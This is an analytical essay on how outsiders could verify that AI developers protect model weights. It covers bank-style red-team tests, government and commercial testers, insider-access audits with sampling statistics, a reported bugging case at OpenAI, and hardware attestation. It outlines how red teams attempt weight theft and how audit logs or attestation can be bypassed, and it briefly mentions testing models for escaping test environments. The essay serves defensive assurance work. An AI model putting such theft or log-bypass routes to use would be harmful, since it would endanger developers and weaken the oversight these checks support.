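Finance has a much more demanding form of attack test. The Bank of England introduced CBEST in 2014 for the firms that matter most to the UK financial system. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common method that national authorities can adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms that the authorities select to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", normally at least every three years. Despite the name, these tests are closer to red-team exercises than to ordinary penetration tests.

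In a test under DORA, the bank first identifies its critical functions, such as payments, and the systems behind them. The supervising authority must approve this scope. Specialists in threat intelligence then study which groups are likely to attack the bank, what they would want and how they usually work. The testers use this research to build scenarios. For example, if criminals have been targeting the bank through its suppliers, a scenario should start with a supplier.

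The testers attack the live systems that customers depend on, because a copy set up for testing may have different settings and nobody watching it. The active phase lasts at least 12 weeks. A small control team inside the bank knows about the test, but the bank's defenders do not. The control team can halt the test if something is about to break. If the testers get stuck, it can also give them help, such as a foothold inside the network, so that they can still test the inner defences in the remaining weeks. Afterwards the testers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses they found.

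The rules also limit a bank's freedom to choose a lenient tester. The threat intelligence must come from outside the bank. Large banks under the European Central Bank's direct supervision must always use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but must use external testers for every third test. Officials monitor the test as it happens and receive a summary of the findings and the plan for fixing the problems.

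At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the test met the legal requirements, so that regulators in other EU countries can accept it without repeating the test. The attestation does not mean that the bank kept the attackers out. The detailed results stay confidential, so the public learns that a serious test took place but not how a particular bank performed. The Bank of England does publish common weaknesses found in CBEST tests, without naming the firms.

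Much of this could apply to AI developers. A scenario might imitate a criminal group that buys a contractor's stolen password and looks for the least protected copy of a model. The testers could try to steal a dummy file of the same size stored beside the real weights, since stealing the real ones would create another copy to protect. If they had not got past the outer defences after four weeks, the control team could lend them a researcher's laptop. RAND's SL3 benchmark already gives its outside testers a similar head start.

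Two parts of bank testing would be harder for AI developers to copy. Specialists can base scenarios for banks on many known attacks, but few attempts to steal model weights are publicly known, and few testers have the skill to imitate an intelligence service. AI developers also have no supervisor that approves the scope of their attack tests and observes the tests. A developer that ran such a test voluntarily could still leave out its cloud partners, hire a weaker team or abandon the exercise when it began to go badly. Twelve weeks is also short compared with the years a state might spend on an attack, though it is long for a commercial test.

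### What a useful public summary would contain

"An independent firm red-teamed our systems and found no critical issues" would be a poor basis for trust. A reader could not tell whether *b* was 40 or 80 per cent, or whether the weights were even among the targets. A page or two could settle most of this without giving away a method of attack:

- **The objective and the result.** The summary should state whether the testers were trying to copy weights or a stand-in for them, and how far they got. "No critical issues" depends on who decides what is critical.
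- **The boundary.** It should name the kinds of system and route that the developer excluded, such as cloud partners, suppliers' software, bribery or physical entry, and state whether the research clusters were in scope.
- **The attacker.** Readers need to know whom the team imitated, what access and inside knowledge it started with, and whether it received help along the way.
- **The effort.** This means the name of the testing firm, the dates, the number of working days and who chose and paid the testers. Ten people for 12 weeks and two people for one week should not produce the same sentence.
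- **Detection.** The developer should give the time from first entry to first alarm and from alarm to lost access, and disclose whether the defenders knew that a test was under way.
- **Repairs.** The summary should give the number of serious flaws that remain open, and whether the testers went back to check the fixes.

The developer can withhold details of the flaws, the names of vulnerable products and the alarm settings, and it can delay publication until it has fixed the flaws. If the testers sign the summary, or an auditor confirms it in a letter, readers don't have to rely on the developer's own account of the result.

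The summary should also account for unpublished tests, because a developer that failed two tests and published only the third, which it passed, would otherwise look the same as one that passed its only test. The developer could announce each exercise before it begins, or have the testing firm or an auditor confirm how many exercises it commissioned that year and in how many the testers reached their objective.

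## Who could test a lab against nation-state attackers?

RAND's two highest security levels are about stopping states, and Anthropic leaves states with new zero-days out of scope. To find out how a developer would fare against such an attacker, someone has to imitate one. A tester would need six things:

1. **Comparable skill.** The team must find its own zero-days, or get them from someone who has, and move through a network without setting off alarms.
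2. **Legal authority.** Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime. A developer can authorise an attack on its own systems, but only Amazon can authorise one on Amazon's data centres.
3. **Knowledge of real attackers' methods.** Much of this is classified.
4. **Access and time.** States can work for years, so a two-week test says little about them.
5. **Independence.** The tester should not gain from a particular result.
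6. **Permission to speak.** Unless the tester can publish something, outsiders learn nothing.

The table rates the main candidates to carry out a test attack on a US developer that has agreed to it. The ratings are rough judgements, because agencies and testing firms disclose little about their best work.

| Candidate | Skill | Authority | Attackers' methods | Access and time | Independence | Permission to speak |
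|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian networks | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the UK signals-intelligence agency GCHQ | Strong | Partial | Strong | Weak | Partial | Partial |
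| Government AI institutes: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial | Strong |
| AI security specialists such as Irregular | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Large security consultancies | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Rival labs and cloud providers | Strong | Partial | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |

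No candidate is strong on everything. The NSA is probably the best at breaking in, but it is among the least able to talk about it. Some large consultancies investigate state break-ins for their clients, so they know a lot about the methods states use. But one of the best known, Mandiant, belongs to Google, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the candidates have done so far

The NSA already scrutinises unreleased frontier models more thoroughly than the public knew, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, and calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models. But that work concerns what the models can do. VandeHei does not describe the NSA attacking a developer's network, and notes that the labs still secure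 themselves.

The official US testing programme has the same focus. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for frontier models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a way to test models' hacking capabilities. Such a test could show that a model is worth stealing without showing whether anyone could steal it. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds also focused on models, urging agencies to test them more rigorously for security threats and for escaping test environments, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

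CAISI has come somewhat closer to testing a developer's security. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of that computer during a session. CAISI was testing a product, however, rather than the servers that store weights. The UK institute has built a simulated network to measure how well models carry out cyberattacks. A version of GPT-5.5 solved it, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), congressional testimony by the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

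CISA has the most relevant public record of running long test attacks on real networks, though not on those of AI developers. Mitch and colleagues describe an eight-month exercise in which CISA's red team attacked a US civilian agency as a sophisticated state would. The UK's NCSC mostly relies on others to do such work. For example, it approves the commercial firms that test UK government systems.

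Private testers have probably done more on developers' own networks, but almost none of it is public. OpenAI named SpecterOps as its tester without giving results. Mitch and colleagues could say only that OpenAI and Anthropic "appear" to bring in outsiders to test their networks periodically. Microsoft and Google have their own red teams, but these aren't independent of the companies they test. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but they examined the models' behavior rather than the companies' security.

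Even a capable team would have no agreed definition of an adequate test. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 of RAND's measures with five existing sets of security guidance. The gaps they found included the exercise that matters most here, in which a team periodically breaks in and tries to take the weights.

### Irregular and the problem of paid testers

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, shows how hard it is to find a tester with both the right knowledge and enough independence from developers. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that the firm's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the report that introduced the five security levels. Its clients include OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of its published work for developers measures how well their models can hack, but in 2025 it also wrote a paper with Anthropic on protecting models with confidential computing. Irregular could therefore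 end up testing defences it had advised a developer on, against a scale its chief executive helped to write.

The case for accepting this is that very few people understand both how a cluster handles weights and how an intelligence service breaks in. The same names recur. Mitch and colleagues thank Sella Nevo and Yogev Bar-On, who both co-wrote the 2024 RAND report with Lahav. A rule that excluded everyone who had worked for a frontier developer would exclude many of the people who know where to look. Irregular also has a reputation to protect, since a theft soon after it approved a client's defences would badly hurt its business.

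A firm that specialises in frontier AI security has few possible customers, so it might lose a large part of its income if one left over an unwelcome opinion. An accounting firm with a thousand clients can afford such a loss. Even if the tester is honest, the developer can choose a narrow scope, hire someone else next year or insist on approving the public summary. A tester that also helped design the defences would be assessing its own work. For much the same reason, US law bars the auditors of listed companies from designing the financial systems they audit.

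There is no public evidence that Irregular has softened a finding. Its conflict of interest is a reason to change who hires the tester, not to dismiss its results. For instance, several developers could pay into a fund, and an outside body could appoint the firm for several years and set the scope of its tests. The firm could also disclose how much of its income comes from the company it is testing. These changes would make it easier for testers to report bad results, but they would not increase the number of people with the skills to do the work.

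### Proposals to use government testers

Mitch and colleagues suggest letting AI developers use red teams from the NSA, CISA and the armed forces. Some of these teams use classified intelligence to imitate Chinese and Russian hackers. They can also stay in a network for months, while commercial engagements typically last two or three. The government already offers such tests free to defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. As a first step, Mitch and colleagues propose "purple teaming", in which the attackers work openly with the company's defenders. This would build trust, though it would not test whether the defenders can detect an attack.

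They also suggest that the government help vet staff. It could give full security clearances to researchers in sensitive roles, but only if they are US citizens. Tailored background checks could cover foreign researchers too, though the government would need new legal powers. In the simplest version, developers would submit names and receive a pass or fail. A similar scheme for chemical plants found at least ten people with suspected terrorist links. But such checks are mainly designed to catch spies and terrorists, and could miss an employee who sells access to pay off a debt.

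Both ideas are voluntary, and Mitch and colleagues rate the voluntary approach low for security. Under their strictest alternative, which would need an act of Congress, a new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect developers of high-risk models, have government teams attack their systems, and have the power to suspend their operations. They expect this option to protect best against states but also to burden the industry most.

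The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, published a more aggressive plan, written by people who worked on RAND's security levels. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would lead quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems, as part of a national effort to make SL5 possible. The agencies would use zero-days, physical break-ins, deception of staff and insiders' credentials, and the company would have to fix critical findings quickly. IFP argues that commercial testers cannot replicate the most advanced state techniques. It also argues that companies will not spend enough on security if left to the market, because each suffers only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind if its rivals spend less.

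IFP is right about techniques that nobody outside an intelligence service knows. But a commercial team can imitate the effect of a zero-day without having one if the developer gives it a foothold inside the network, as banks do when their testers get stuck. This would test the claim that one failure is not enough to lose the weights, though it would not show how likely the first break-in was.

The December ratings prompted two former officials to call for more government involvement. Brianna Rosen said the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialised expertise, according to Mehta. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said developers should "frankly be required to do a lot more". According to Faisal, Neuberger also saw a mismatch between what the labs say about the risks and what they spend on security. Rosen's proposal would address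 a lack of information and skill, but a requirement would also reach developers that lack the incentive. Developers could lack all three, in which case free government testing would mostly help those that were already willing.

### What the state would bring with it

Secrecy is the most serious obstacle for anyone who wants public evidence. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in its framework for testing models or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The NSA's deputy director also declined to name the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the government tested weight security with the same secrecy, developers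 might become much more secure without outsiders having any more reason to believe it.

Agencies can publish some lessons from their tests without naming the organisations they tested. In 2023, the NSA and CISA issued a joint list of common security mistakes that their teams had found in large organisations. But it is harder to keep an organisation anonymous when it is one of half a dozen frontier developers than when it is one of hundreds of agencies and contractors. It would be more useful for the agency to sign the same kind of public summary as a commercial tester, and the developer could agree to this in advance.

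The NSA also has a reason to keep some software flaws secret, because it uses them to spy. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it secret. If NSA testers could reach a developer's weights through a flaw that the agency was also using against a foreign government, they might avoid that route, which would make a clean result misleading. Or they might use it and refuse to explain how they got in, so the developer could not fix it. Keeping flaws secret also puts everyone else at risk. In 2017, someone leaked EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, and within weeks the WannaCry attack had used it to disrupt hospitals and companies around the world. A testing agreement could require the agency to report every flaw it uses, but the agency would then probably avoid using its best ones in the test.

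The CIA's role in IFP's plan raises a separate legal problem, because US law bars the agency from "internal security functions". Lawyers would have to decide whether those include a break-in that a Californian company has agreed to.

Foreign customers may also object. A European bank might not want the NSA inside a network that handles its documents, even for a test. The testers could reduce this concern by attacking a cluster that holds no customer data, but the test would then leave out the product servers, which also hold weights. The NSA is one of the attackers Chinese developers most need to stop. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's spy chief, named two US models in September as cybersecurity risks to his country. The best available testers for one country's developers are among the most likely attackers of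 the other's, so no intelligence agency could give assurance that both sides would accept.

Finally, there may not be enough testers. Mitch and colleagues report that government red teams struggle to keep staff and that CISA's team shrank in early 2025. Testing each of the Frontier Model Forum's six members on IFP's quarterly schedule would mean 24 exercises a year. That would occupy about six teams full-time if each exercise lasted 12 weeks, or 16 teams if each lasted eight months, like CISA's. The quarterly schedule therefore conflicts with the long campaigns that make government testers valuable. One eight-month exercise a year at each developer would need only four teams.

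Splitting the work between organisations could avoid some of these problems. An intelligence agency could provide descriptions of recent attacks that it had cleared for release, a commercial team could carry out the test, and an outside body could pay the team and publish a summary. The NSA would not need to enter the lab's network or reveal its own tools. The test would still miss methods too secret to describe, so it could support a claim of security against many state operations but not against the most advanced.

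### Will AI make state-grade testing cheaper?

AI has already made one scarce resource, the zero-day, easier to find. Meserole traces about a year of progress. In 2024, an AI system found and fixed a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley used the leading models of the time to find 15 zero-days, and Google's Big Sleep system then found about 20. The break-ins by Hacktron and Cathedral suggest that small teams with AI can now do work that once needed many more specialists.

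Current AI systems make testing by small firms more useful, but they help much less with other methods that states use: recruiting insiders, tampering with hardware and hiding in networks for years. Independent testers may also depend on the companies they are supposed to test. Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that give selected defenders access to their advanced cyber capabilities, so a tester might need a developer's permission to use the best tool for attacking that developer or its rival.

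Attackers benefit too. Meserole reports that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI agents at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to stealing data. According to Johnson's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026), cheaper models have also become much better at hacking, so developers cannot protect themselves just by restricting the strongest ones.

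As attacks become cheaper, a developer needs stronger security to keep the risk of theft the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that a serious attempt to steal weights costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of success. An attacker with $10 million can make ten attempts, with about a 10 per cent chance that at least one succeeds if they are independent. If AI cuts the cost to $100,000, the same attacker can make 100 attempts, and the chance rises to about 63 per cent. To bring it back to 10 per cent, the developer would have to make each attempt about ten times less likely to succeed. Cheaper testing would help only if the developer also fixed what the testers found. A test report should state which AI models the testers used, so that readers can tell when it is out of date.

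AI could also help attackers decrypt weights they have already intercepted. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, VandeHei reports. They have not broken it, and the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers are unaffected. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own security upgrades to 2027 (Ma, 2026). Until then, a spy could record an encrypted copy of the weights as it travels between data centres and wait for a way to read it. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. A red team that only tried to break into the servers would not detect this interception, so it should also check which links still carry weights under the older encryption.

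## How could an outsider check who has access to the weights?

A spy who cannot break into a developer's network can try to recruit someone who works for the developer. Limiting how many people can access the weights leaves fewer people to bribe or blackmail, so a developer might reassure outsiders by stating how many have access. Before checking that number, an outsider has to find out what kind of access the developer counted.

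### Why one headcount misleads

The table separates five kinds of access. The numbers in the last column describe an imaginary lab.

| Kind of access | Who usually has it | How it could lead to a theft | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the model | Customers and most staff | Only indirectly, by training an imitation on the model's answers | Millions |
| Running jobs on machines that hold weights | Researchers, and engineers who keep the service running | A job could read the weights from memory or disk if nothing blocks it | 600 |
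| Reading or copying the files | A few engineers | They can copy the weights directly | 18 |
| Approving or granting access | Managers and system administrators | They could approve an accomplice's request or change their own permissions | 25 |
| Physical or administrative access at a cloud provider | The provider's technicians and administrators | They could copy a machine's memory, or send a copy of the model to a machine they control | 400 |

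This lab could truthfully say that 18 people have access to its weights. It could also say 600, or up to about 1,000, depending on how many people belong to more than one group. RAND's SL3 benchmark avoids this ambiguity by setting separate limits on how many people can copy the weights and how many can only run code on them.

A headcount can also fall without making theft any harder. Suppose ten of the 18 engineers lose their permission to copy the files but can still start jobs under an automated account that has that permission. The lab can now report eight people with access, although the same 18 could still get a copy. A headcount also doesn't distinguish an engineer who can read the files at any time from one who gets two hours of access after a colleague approves. The lab would tell outsiders more by publishing, for each row, how many people have permanent access and how many have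 access on request.

### The dispute over Anthropic's insiders

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 promise to exclude "sophisticated" insiders, while still covering "basic" insiders and corporate espionage teams. The two kinds of insider differ in access, not skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has persistent access to the systems that process weights, or can request time-limited access to them.

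In November 2025, the LessWrong user habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that these terms probably put Anthropic in breach of its own policy, which promised to withstand corporate espionage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in many of their data centres. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's own team could get almost unlimited physical access to a machine holding the weights and could alter the records of who had been near it. Protecting a machine's memory from someone with that access is extremely difficult, and habryka noted that most of the protections Anthropic had recommended in a paper on the subject were not standard practice in data centres.

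Habryka thought such a theft unlikely, estimating about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The objection was mainly that a written promise should mean what it appears to mean.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, but that he could not discuss particular partners. He later added that excluding sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, at first agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners.

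Habryka objected that everyone consulted had taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people. If the word included cloud staff, the excluded group might number 2,000 to 3,000, rather than the 50 to 100 readers would expect. Karnofsky answered that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and he did not believe thousands of people at partner companies had it. He did not know why the policy referred to "systems that process" weights instead.

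In a later reply, Karnofsky said he thought the promise covered attacks by partner staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he said that this was not his call and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

The discussion ended with a much more demanding promise than Clinton's second reply implied. If the promise covers attacks by a technician who can open the server, Anthropic has to protect the weights from that technician, perhaps with hardware that releases decryption keys only to approved machines. Neither side offered evidence that could settle whether Anthropic does this. Habryka reasoned from public lists of the regions where Claude is available, and Karnofsky relied on his impression from inside the company. An auditor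 would need the cloud providers' records, which neither of them cited.

### What the 2026 definition leaves within the promise

Karnofsky said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. But in its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic kept almost the same definition of sophisticated insiders, which covers anyone who "can request time-limited access", and again excluded them. The table compares that wording with Karnofsky's narrower reading of the exclusion.

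| Person | Under the February wording | If only authorised access to weights counts |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter with no way to request access | Within the promise | Within the promise |
| Engineer who runs jobs on the servers but may not read the weight files | Excluded | Within the promise |
| Researcher who can request the files for a few hours | Excluded | Probably excluded |
| Cloud technician who can open the servers | Excluded if cloud staff count as insiders | Within the promise |

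The phrase "can request" may exclude the most people from Anthropic's promise. If any engineer may file a request, the promise does not cover most of Anthropic's technical staff, including those who have never touched the weights. It covers only the insiders who would find it hardest to steal the weights. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic mentions only persistent access when it describes the exclusion, so a reader who missed the footnote would think the promise covered people who have to request access.

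The promise excludes attacks by researchers themselves, but it covers a criminal group that steals a researcher's login. This is one reason two-person approval is still useful.

Anthropic could make the exclusion much easier to judge by publishing how many people fall under it, with separate figures for its own staff, contractors and cloud providers. Excluding 60 people would be a modest exception, but excluding 3,000 would mean the promise covered little insider risk beyond people with no obvious means of stealing anything.

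### An access audit, step by step

An auditor could not confirm such figures from the developer's lists alone. Most of the work is comparing two records that different people or systems produced and asking about every mismatch.

1. **Copies.** The auditor takes the developer's list of copies and searches the storage systems for any set of files large enough to be another. A search for exact duplicates would miss a copy saved at lower numerical precision. Bills obtained directly from the cloud providers can expose a storage account that is missing from the list, and deployment records show which servers have loaded the model into memory.

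2. **People.** The auditor compares payroll and contractor lists with the identity system, the software that manages staff accounts and permissions. Someone may have access only because their team belongs to a larger group, so the auditor has to trace each permission down to named people. Every automated account needs an owner too. AI agents that hold internal credentials now also count as insiders, and belong on the list. Cloud technicians will not appear in the developer's identity system, so the provider has to supply its own records.

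3. **Approvals.** Software can match every approval with every logged access, in both directions. An access without an approval may be a breach. An approval with no access after it may only mean that the person changed their mind, but a large number of them suggests that the log is missing entries.

4. **Samples.** For a random selection of accesses, the auditor asks what the work was, why the approver agreed, and whether the person made a copy. If so, that copy should be on the list from the first step. An approver who accepted 40 requests in a row within seconds followed the rule without providing much protection.

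5. **Leavers.** Payroll shows who left or changed jobs during the year, and the identity system shows when their access ended. Saved keys and open sessions can keep working after an account closes. To test for this, the auditor can create a fictitious employee with access to a dummy file, log in, have the personnel department record a resignation, and time how long the session and keys last.

6. **Logs.** The auditor asks an administrator to try to delete an entry. A good system sends each entry at once to a second system that other people run. It can also include in every entry a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that a deletion breaks the chain. Finally, the auditor opens the dummy file by ten different routes and looks for ten entries. If only seven appear, three routes bypass the log.

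Some of the results would help a thief, especially one on the staff, so *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers confidentially share detailed evidence on insider threats with regulators. Publishing the total number of people in each group would be much safer than publishing the routes that bypass the log.

### What 60 clean samples show

Suppose the auditor picks 60 accesses at random from the year's log and finds that all of them followed the rules. If a fraction *p* of all accesses had broken the rules, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would be

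(1 − *p*)⁶⁰.

If 5 per cent of accesses broke the rules, the chance of finding no violations in a random sample of 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. An auditor who finds none can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 5 per cent. If one of the 60 accesses had broken the rules, that limit would rise to just under 8 per cent.

Dividing three by the number of clean samples gives roughly the same limit. The auditor would need about 300 clean samples to get the limit down to 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to get it down to 0.1 per cent.

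An upper limit of 5 per cent on the share of accesses that broke the rules may be good enough for a routine control, but it is weak evidence against theft. In a year with 20,000 accesses, up to 1,000 could have broken the rules within that limit. If one of the 20,000 was a theft, a random sample of 60 would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. The auditor should therefore examine every unusual access, such as a very large transfer or an access by someone who had just resigned, and sample the rest at random.

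If automated systems made 19,000 of the 20,000 accesses and people made the other 1,000, a sample of 60 would include only about three by people. An auditor worried about insiders should take a separate sample of 60 from those 1,000.

Sampling the log can only check accesses that were logged. A technician who removes a disk from a server, or an administrator who uses an unmonitored route, leaves no entry to sample. Checking 3,000 entries would not reveal either, but the dummy file and the search for unlisted copies might.

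### What staff vetting can catch

Developers can also screen people before giving them access. An auditor can sample the people with access and confirm that the developer completed each person's checks before their first access and repeated them on schedule. This would show that the developer follows its procedure, but not that the people are trustworthy.

Sometimes a company does not know whom it has hired. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), states try to get at US AI technology by recruiting insiders and by placing people in remote jobs under false identities. Some applicants have used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs to get IT jobs, and some have worked through "laptop farms", where an accomplice keeps the employer's laptops at a plausible address. Ordinary background and identity checks may not stop them. Handing each new employee their laptop in person would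 make this kind of deception harder.

Employees who might steal the weights are hard to identify because they are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two of a lab's 2,000 employees would sell the weights, and that screening flags half of such people but also 2 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 41 people, including only one of the two who would sell. The lab could not dismiss all 41, and investigating them could drive away honest staff.

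Nobody has the data to improve these guesses much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so developers have no known weight thieves whose backgrounds they could study.

### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of secretly recording conversations at the company's San Francisco offices. The complaint describes a device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI found it on 30 September and installed a camera, which filmed the engineer checking behind the television. He has pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (凤凰网, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

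His history would probably have reassured an employer. He had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. His lawyers say he had lived in the United States for 15 years, attended MIT and Berkeley, and become a permanent resident in 2020 (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*). He was weeks away from an interview for US citizenship.

Prosecutors say he was in regular contact with people connected to the Saudi government, and they quote messages from May 2026, ten months after he joined the company. They also say investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). But they have not charged him with spying. The judge who ordered his release on bond in November said there was "no spy story" in the case at that point, according to AFP's *US Judge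 Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Prosecutors have since asked the court to detain him again.

If the allegations are true, a check at hiring would have been too early to find those messages, and an audit of access to weights would have missed the recordings. Recording with a microphone in a meeting room requires none of the five kinds of access, but it could pick up research ideas or details that would help someone plan a theft.

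Four days after the arrest, with the investigation still going on, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The strength of that statement depends on whether his job gave him legitimate access to any systems that hold weights, which OpenAI did not disclose. If it didn't, he would have had to break in or use someone else's account, and OpenAI would have had more chances to notice. If it did, outsiders would need to know that the logs cover all 15 months of his employment and that he could not have changed them.

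## Can hardware prove where the weights are and who can use them?

An outsider may not trust the people who supply staff lists and access logs. Confidential computing, which RAND includes in SL4, offers another kind of evidence. It lets a developer keep its weights encrypted everywhere except inside protected areas of particular chips.

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a machine that even the machine's operating system cannot read. In remote attestation, the chips sign a report of what they are running, and someone elsewhere checks it.

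### One weight file, from storage to accelerator

Suppose a lab wants to run a 1-terabyte model at a cloud provider it doesn't fully trust. The steps below draw on Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. NVIDIA makes most accelerators, the chips that do the bulk of a model's arithmetic.

1. **Encryption.** The lab encrypts the weight file, uploads it to the provider's storage and keeps the decryption key on a separate key server. Anyone who copies the file at this stage gets unreadable data. In Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the lab also signs the file.
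2. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, it computes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing one character of the software gives a different fingerprint.
3. **Signature.** The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The chips then sign reports containing the fingerprints and the public key. Each NVIDIA accelerator signs with a key that the factory fused into it and that no software can read.
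4. **Comparison.** A verifier checks that the signatures come from genuine chips and compares the fingerprints with a list of expected values. NVIDIA runs a service that does this.
5. **Release.** If everything matches, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it. Only that enclave has the private key that opens it.
6. **Loading.** The enclave decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the short trip to the accelerators, which decrypt them in their own memory.

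If the provider had altered the software to save a copy of the weights, the fingerprint would not match and the key server would not release the key.

A match shows that the machine is running the expected software, but not that the software is safe. If the approved version has a bug that leaks weights, every machine running it will still pass the check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everyone who relies on the enclave to be able to audit its source code. They also suggest a reproducible build, in which two parties separately turn the same source code into a program and confirm that the results are identical. Otherwise, whoever built the program could have added code that isn't in the audited source. The lab must also remove old versions from the approved list, or an attacker could run one with a known flaw, pass the check and exploit the flaw.

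Attestation identifies chips and programs, not people. It can show that only a certain program can decrypt the weights, but the program's rules determine who may use it. A verifier can use attestation to check the list of approved users if the list is part of the measured software, but not if staff load it as a setting after start-up, because the software's fingerprint will then be the same whoever is on the list.

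### What the protection costs

Recent server processors from Intel and AMD can protect a whole virtual machine in this way, and NVIDIA has offered matching protection for its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations of accelerators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the protection's effect on performance by running the same work with it on and off, on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators. NVIDIA ran its own test on the newer B300.

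| Work | Who measured it | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests, well-configured software | Asad and Grunseid | 1.5% on four accelerators, about 3% on eight |
| The same, with very short answers | Asad and Grunseid | About 14% |
| Answering requests on one accelerator, standard software | Asad and Grunseid | 34 to 39% |
| Training on eight accelerators | Asad and Grunseid | 10 to 13%, or 24% with a less precise number format |
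| Answering requests on the B300 | NVIDIA | 1.0 to 7.5% |

NVIDIA advertises "up to" 98 per cent of normal performance, but some of its own results are well below that. The two tests broadly agree that the accelerators calculate as fast as before and that the delay comes from encrypting data passed between chips. The worst figures for answering requests came from software that stopped to wait for each encrypted transfer. Asad and Grunseid fixed this and reduced the performance loss to below 1 per cent.

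Cost is therefore a weak excuse for not protecting the weights of a model that is on sale. Protecting weights during training is more expensive. A slowdown of 10 to 13 per cent would add $10 million to $13 million to the cost of a $100 million training run, if the slowdown were the same across thousands of accelerators.

### Does it extend across many linked accelerators?

An earlier NVIDIA driver release could protect only one Blackwell accelerator at a time. By mid-2026, the protection covered eight, with encrypted links between them. Eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, too little for the largest models. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting by the research group FAR.AI, concluded that existing systems were typically unsuitable for running or training the most powerful models.

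NVIDIA has since widened its support. Its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators and 36 processors, treats the whole rack as one protected area, and VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to do so. In October, NVIDIA extended support to the older Grace Blackwell NVL72, which also has 72 accelerators, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Such a rack should hold a model of several terabytes, but the verifier must then confirm that dozens of chips and switches form a single trusted system. A talk on NVIDIA's technology at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) listed this as a challenge.

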